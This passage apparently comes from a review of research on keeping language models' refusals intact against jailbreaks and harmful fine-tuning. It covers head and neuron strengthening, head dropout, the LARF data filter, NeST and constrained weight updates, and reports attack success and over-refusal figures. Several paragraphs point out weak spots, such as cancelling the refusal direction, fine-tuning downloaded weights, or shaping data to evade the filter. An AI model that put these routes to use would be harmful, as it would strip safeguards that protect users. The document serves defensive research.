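| Llama-2-7b-chat | 53% → 87% | 86% → 94% | 69.4% → 64.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 36% → 62% | 2% → 34% | 31.6% → 48.3% |
| Guanaco-7B | 10% → 18% | 0% → 6% | 19.7% → 26.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 30% → 70% | 4% → 20% | 18.8% → 28.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 53% → 83% | 48% → 94% | 26.1% → 35.9% |

One of the paper's tables gives 89% instead of 83% for Qwen3-4B, but the published average matches the lower figure. Human ratings also showed a gain. A person who labelled 100 shuffled replies without knowing which model wrote them rated 68% of the original models' replies safe, compared with 94% of the strengthened models' replies.

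Strengthening raised over-refusal in five of the six models. Chu and colleagues call the changes marginal, but users would notice Mistral's rise of almost 17 points. Chu and colleagues also report an average loss of 1.7% on four standard benchmarks, though the scores they print give about 2.0 points. Qwen2.5-7B lost more on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, falling from 79.2% to 71.6%. Llama-2-7b-chat became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

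Scaling the components too strongly can make a model less safe. With only the heads strengthened and the factor for detection heads fixed at 2, Llama-2-7b-chat gave 85% safe replies under the GCG attack when the factor for refusal heads was 2, 53% when it was 3 and 5% when it was 4. A likely reason is that strong scaling damages the model's general abilities. Raising the detection factor from 2 to 3 in Qwen3-4B lowered its score on the MMLU knowledge test from 70.3% to 43.5% and its safe replies from 94% to 59%. Anyone using the method therefore has to tune the factors and check general abilities for each model.

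Chu and colleagues compare their method with several other defences. On three models attacked with GCG, their method produced an average of 98% safe replies, compared with 83% for adding the refusal direction to the activations. SmoothLLM, which runs the model on six slightly altered copies of each prompt, produced 97% with about six times the computation. Chu and colleagues did not test strengthening an equal number of random heads and neurons, which would show how much the located components matter. Lee and colleagues include such an untargeted comparison among their five checks for a defence.

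Rebuilding the attack against the edited weights is a good test of an attacker who responds to the defence. But the researchers did not test attackers who change the weights, and they acknowledge that further fine-tuning might reorganise the strengthened components. Publishing a strengthened model also does not protect the original, which people can still download. Strengthening may also make refusal depend more on the same few components, so that disabling them does more damage.

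### Training that spreads refusal over more heads

Huang and colleagues try to make refusal depend on more heads, so that losing a few weakens it less. Part of their argument is that jailbreak prompts already bypass the most important heads. In Llama-2-7b-chat, the eight heads with the strongest output along the refusal direction contributed much less on jailbreak prompts than on plain harmful requests. Different attacks weakened different heads. One attack almost completely bypassed head 1 in layer 12 but increased the output of head 15 in layer 16.

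Attention Head-level Dropout switches off each head with probability 0.5 while the model trains on refusals. It doubles the outputs of the remaining heads to keep the expected total the same. If refusal depended on a single head, that head would be off in half of all training steps, and the model would be penalised each time. If ten heads carried the signal and any three were enough, fewer than three would remain in only about 5% of steps. Training therefore favours spreading refusal across many heads.

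The training data contain 256 harmful instructions with the model's own replies to them, and harmless instructions from Alpaca, also with the model's own replies. The researchers minimise

$$0.2\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[-\log p_{0.5}(y\mid x)\big] + 0.8\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\big[-\log p_{0}(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $p_{0.5}$ is the model with half its heads dropped on average and $p_0$ is the model with every head working. The second term is there to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. Although the researchers had located the important heads, they apply dropout to every layer, because they worry that targeting particular layers would fit the method too closely to one model. They use the located heads to diagnose the problem and to check the result.

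For that check, they repeated their ablation experiment on the retrained models. The rate of harmful replies now rose much more gradually as they masked more heads, so refusal depended less on the highest-ranked ones.

The retrained models were also more resistant to jailbreaks. The four attacks tested had produced harmful replies from the original models 38% to 100% of the time. After retraining, the rates fell to between 0% and 2% for Llama-2-7b-chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat. Qwen2-7B-Instruct remained more vulnerable, with 21% harmful replies under one attack and 8% under another.

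The side effects were small. Across seven benchmarks and four models, the largest drop was about 2.5 points, for Llama-2-7b-chat on science questions. Llama-2-7b-chat refused 81.1% of harmless prompts that look harmful, up from 79.1%, while the other three models refused slightly fewer than before. The models therefore didn't become safer by refusing everything, although Llama-2-7b-chat already refused most of these prompts.

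It is unclear from the main text whether Huang and colleagues rebuilt the attack prompts against the retrained models. This matters because the share of safe replies from Chu and colleagues' strengthened Qwen2.5-7B fell by 19 points when the attack was rebuilt. The main results also compare each retrained model with the original, so some of the improvement could come from the extra training on refusals. Comparison with a copy trained on the same examples without dropout would separate the effect of dropout from that of the extra training.

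Spreading refusal over more heads makes it harder to remove by disabling heads, but someone with the weights has other options. Many heads may still write along the same refusal direction, in which case cancelling that direction in the activations would affect them all. Fine-tuning can also change every head together, so there is little reason to expect that spreading refusal would stop harmful fine-tuning, which the main experiments do not include.

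### Filtering the training data

A company that fine-tunes models for customers can also remove the training examples that weaken refusal most. Moderation filters cannot find such examples in harmless data, so Li, Li and colleagues score the examples using the model's internal vectors, a method they call Layer-Aware Representation Filtering (LARF).

LARF reads the vectors at the layer that changes refusal most when the researchers rescale it, such as layer 13 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The score compares each training example with two reference sets. Both contain the same 100 harmful instructions, but one pairs them with harmful answers and the other with refusals. The researchers average the vector at the final token over each set, which gives $r_{\text{unsafe}}$ and $r_{\text{safe}}$. For a training example with vector $r_i$,

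$$\mathrm{score}_i = \cos(r_i, r_{\text{unsafe}}) - \cos(r_i, r_{\text{safe}}).$$

An example with a similarity of 0.60 to the harmful answers and 0.50 to the refusals scores 0.10, while one with similarities of 0.45 and 0.55 scores −0.10. The filter would remove the first example before the second, even if both were about cooking.

To test the ranking, the researchers fine-tuned models on only the 1,000 highest- or lowest-scoring examples from two public datasets of ordinary instructions. The table gives the attack success rate against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HarmBench.

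| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 1,000 random examples | 18.5% | 51.0% |
| 1,000 highest-scoring examples | 39.0% | 85.0% |
| 1,000 lowest-scoring examples | 0.0% | 1.0% |

The score predicts which ordinary examples damage refusal, and the choice of layer matters. When the researchers ranked Alpaca examples for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each layer from 11 to 31, the ranking from layer 13 gave the most damaging set on all three safety benchmarks. This supports using rescaling to choose a layer.

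Much of what the score measures may be style. In Alpaca, 872 of the 1,000 highest-scoring examples for Llama-3.1 had answers formatted as lists, compared with about 276 per 1,000 in the whole dataset. These answers were also about two and a half times the average length. The lowest-scoring answers were very short, and only 5 in 1,000 were lists. Li, Li and colleagues suggest that long, structured answers weaken refusal because models usually refuse briefly. If so, a filter that removed only long lists might do nearly as well and would be a useful baseline.

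The researchers then tested LARF as a defence. They took 10,000 examples each of programming, medical questions and mathematics, removed the 2,000 with the highest scores, and trained on the rest. For comparison, they removed 2,000 random examples instead. Each cell gives the share of harmful requests whose replies GPT-4o gave the highest harm rating, first with random removal and then with LARF.

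| Model | Programming | Medical questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 28.0% → 22.0% | 29.3% → 28.8% | 18.8% → 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 14.5% → 10.3% | 11.0% → 10.3% | 14.5% → 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.5% → 31.5% | 25.8% → 20.5% | 26.3% → 25.5% |

LARF never did worse than random removal, and the models scored about the same on their new tasks. But the average improvement was under 3 points, and for mathematics it was less than one point in every model. The ranking test compared the extremes of each dataset. Here, 8,000 examples remained after filtering, and together they could still weaken refusal. Of the three models with 32 to 72 billion parameters trained on the medical data, one improved by 6 points and the other two by less than one point.

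The filter scored Alpaca in half an hour on one graphics processor. A rival method that uses gradients took 3 hours on four processors, and another that trains a separate ranking model took 6 hours on eight. But the filter removes a fifth of the customer's training data, which may matter more when the dataset is small.

Li, Li and colleagues did not test training data written to evade the filter. They note that the gradient method reads only the first ten tokens of each answer, so an attacker could place harmful material later. Their own score uses only the vector at the final token, which an attacker who knew this might also be able to influence. They acknowledge that filtering data cannot fully prevent the loss of refusal and recommend combining it with safer training methods. The filter also can't protect public weights unless whoever fine-tunes them chooses to use it.

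### Training only the safety neurons

SPPFT freezes the located layers and trains everything else. NeST, by Behrouzi and colleagues, instead trains only the neurons they have linked to harmful prompts and freezes the rest of the model. It aims to add refusals with little compute and without changing the parts of the model used for other tasks.

The selection was fairly stable. The selected sets had an average intersection over union of 77% when the researchers changed the probe's random seed, and 90% when they switched between two collections of harmful prompts. Agreement between two collections is a much easier test than agreement across ten, which Li, Su and colleagues required for other methods.

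Behrouzi and colleagues then group neurons that respond to similar prompts and train one shared change for each group. For neuron $i$ in group $c(i)$,

$$w_i' = w_i + u_{c(i)},$$

where $w_i$ is the neuron's frozen input weights and $u_{c(i)}$ is the trained change. Suppose a layer has 300 selected neurons with 2,000 input weights each. Training them separately would mean learning 600,000 numbers, but with three groups it means learning 6,000. After training, the researchers add the changes to the weights, so the model runs as fast as before.

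The NeST experiments used 20,000 training examples, half of them plain harmful requests with refusals and half harmless questions with answers, and tested ten text models on 1,000 jailbreak prompts of a kind that had not appeared in training. NeST lowered the average attack success rate from 44.5% to 1.1%, compared with 1.0% for training the whole model and 7.6% for LoRA. NeST trained 0.4 million parameters on average, while training the whole model involved 7.6 billion.

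NeST's advantage over LoRA depends partly on the judge. When Llama-Guard-3 scored the replies, the average rate of harmful replies was 17.0% for the original models, 4.4% for LoRA and 3.9% for NeST. NeST greatly reduced harmful replies under both judges, but the Llama-Guard-3 scores are only weak evidence that training selected neurons works better than ordinary lightweight training.

The method also repaired models that other people had fine-tuned for tasks such as medicine, finance and Korean. Across ten such models, the attack success rate fell from 53.8% to 0.8% when the researchers reused the neurons found in the original model and trained new changes for them. A provider could use this repair but would have to repeat it after each round of fine-tuning.

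Average scores fell by 0.9 points on school mathematics, 4.9 on science questions and 3.7 on MMLU. The models refused 0.9% of 500 harmless prompts, but this is weak evidence that they rarely over-refuse, because the prompts came from the same collection as the harmless half of the training data and did not resemble harmful requests.

Behrouzi and colleagues assume that the model runs on a company's servers and that an attacker may know how NeST works but can only send prompts. In one test on Phi-4, an automated search that mutates jailbreak prompts succeeded in 0.78% of 20,000 attempts before NeST and 0.03% afterward. That attack was already weak against the original model, so it is not a demanding test. The researchers exclude attackers who can see or change the weights, and say that such an attacker could work directly on the final model whatever method had produced its refusals.

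### Limiting how the weights may move

Two other methods protect directions in the space of weights rather than whole heads or layers. Kim and colleagues argue that freezing individual weights often fails because the information behind refusal is spread across combinations of them. Suppose refusal depends on the sum of two weights, 3 and 2. If we freeze only the first, training can still change the second from 2 to −1, which lowers the sum from 5 to 2. If we instead describe the pair by its sum and difference, we can freeze the sum and let training change the difference.

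Kim and colleagues find such coordinates from the model's activity on harmful requests paired with refusals. For each weight matrix $W$, they compute the main directions of the vectors that enter it and use these as the columns of a matrix $U$. They rewrite the weights as $\tilde W = WU$, use gradients on the same kind of data to find the entries of $\tilde W$ that matter most for refusal, and freeze those entries while training the others.

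In their comparison on a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B, freezing 10% of the new coordinates gave a harm measure of 14.67 after fine-tuning on a new task, lower than the 18.43 from freezing half of the original weights. This is one set of comparisons on one model, for a developer who wants to keep the model safe while teaching it something new. It doesn't show that the frozen coordinates would stop someone trying to remove refusal.

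Zhang and colleagues restrict each training step instead, to avoid the conflict they had found between learning a task and preserving refusal. They report that refusal-preserving changes lie in a small set of directions, and that a single safety example is enough to estimate the main one. Their method, Safety-Preserving Fine-tuning, removes the part of each task update that conflicts with safety. If the update is $(3, -4)$ and the safety direction is $(0, 1)$, the update moves 4 units against safety, and removing that movement leaves $(3, 0)$. Zhu and colleagues' safety-direction penalty for reasoning models discourages similar movement, but in the model's internal vectors instead of its weights.

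Zhang and colleagues designed the method for long training runs, in which earlier defences weaken. One of those defences trains the model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on 100 harmful examples with this protection, its attack success rate was 4.6% after 5 passes through the data and 26.4% after 20. Without protection, the rate was 95.5% after 5 passes. The researchers report that their method keeps task performance and recovers nearly all of the model's original safety, even when the training data are harmful.

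The assumed attacker can upload any data but cannot change the training objective or the optimiser. This is realistic for a commercial fine-tuning service but not for a public model, because anyone who has downloaded the weights controls the training run and can leave out the step that removes the conflicting part of each update.
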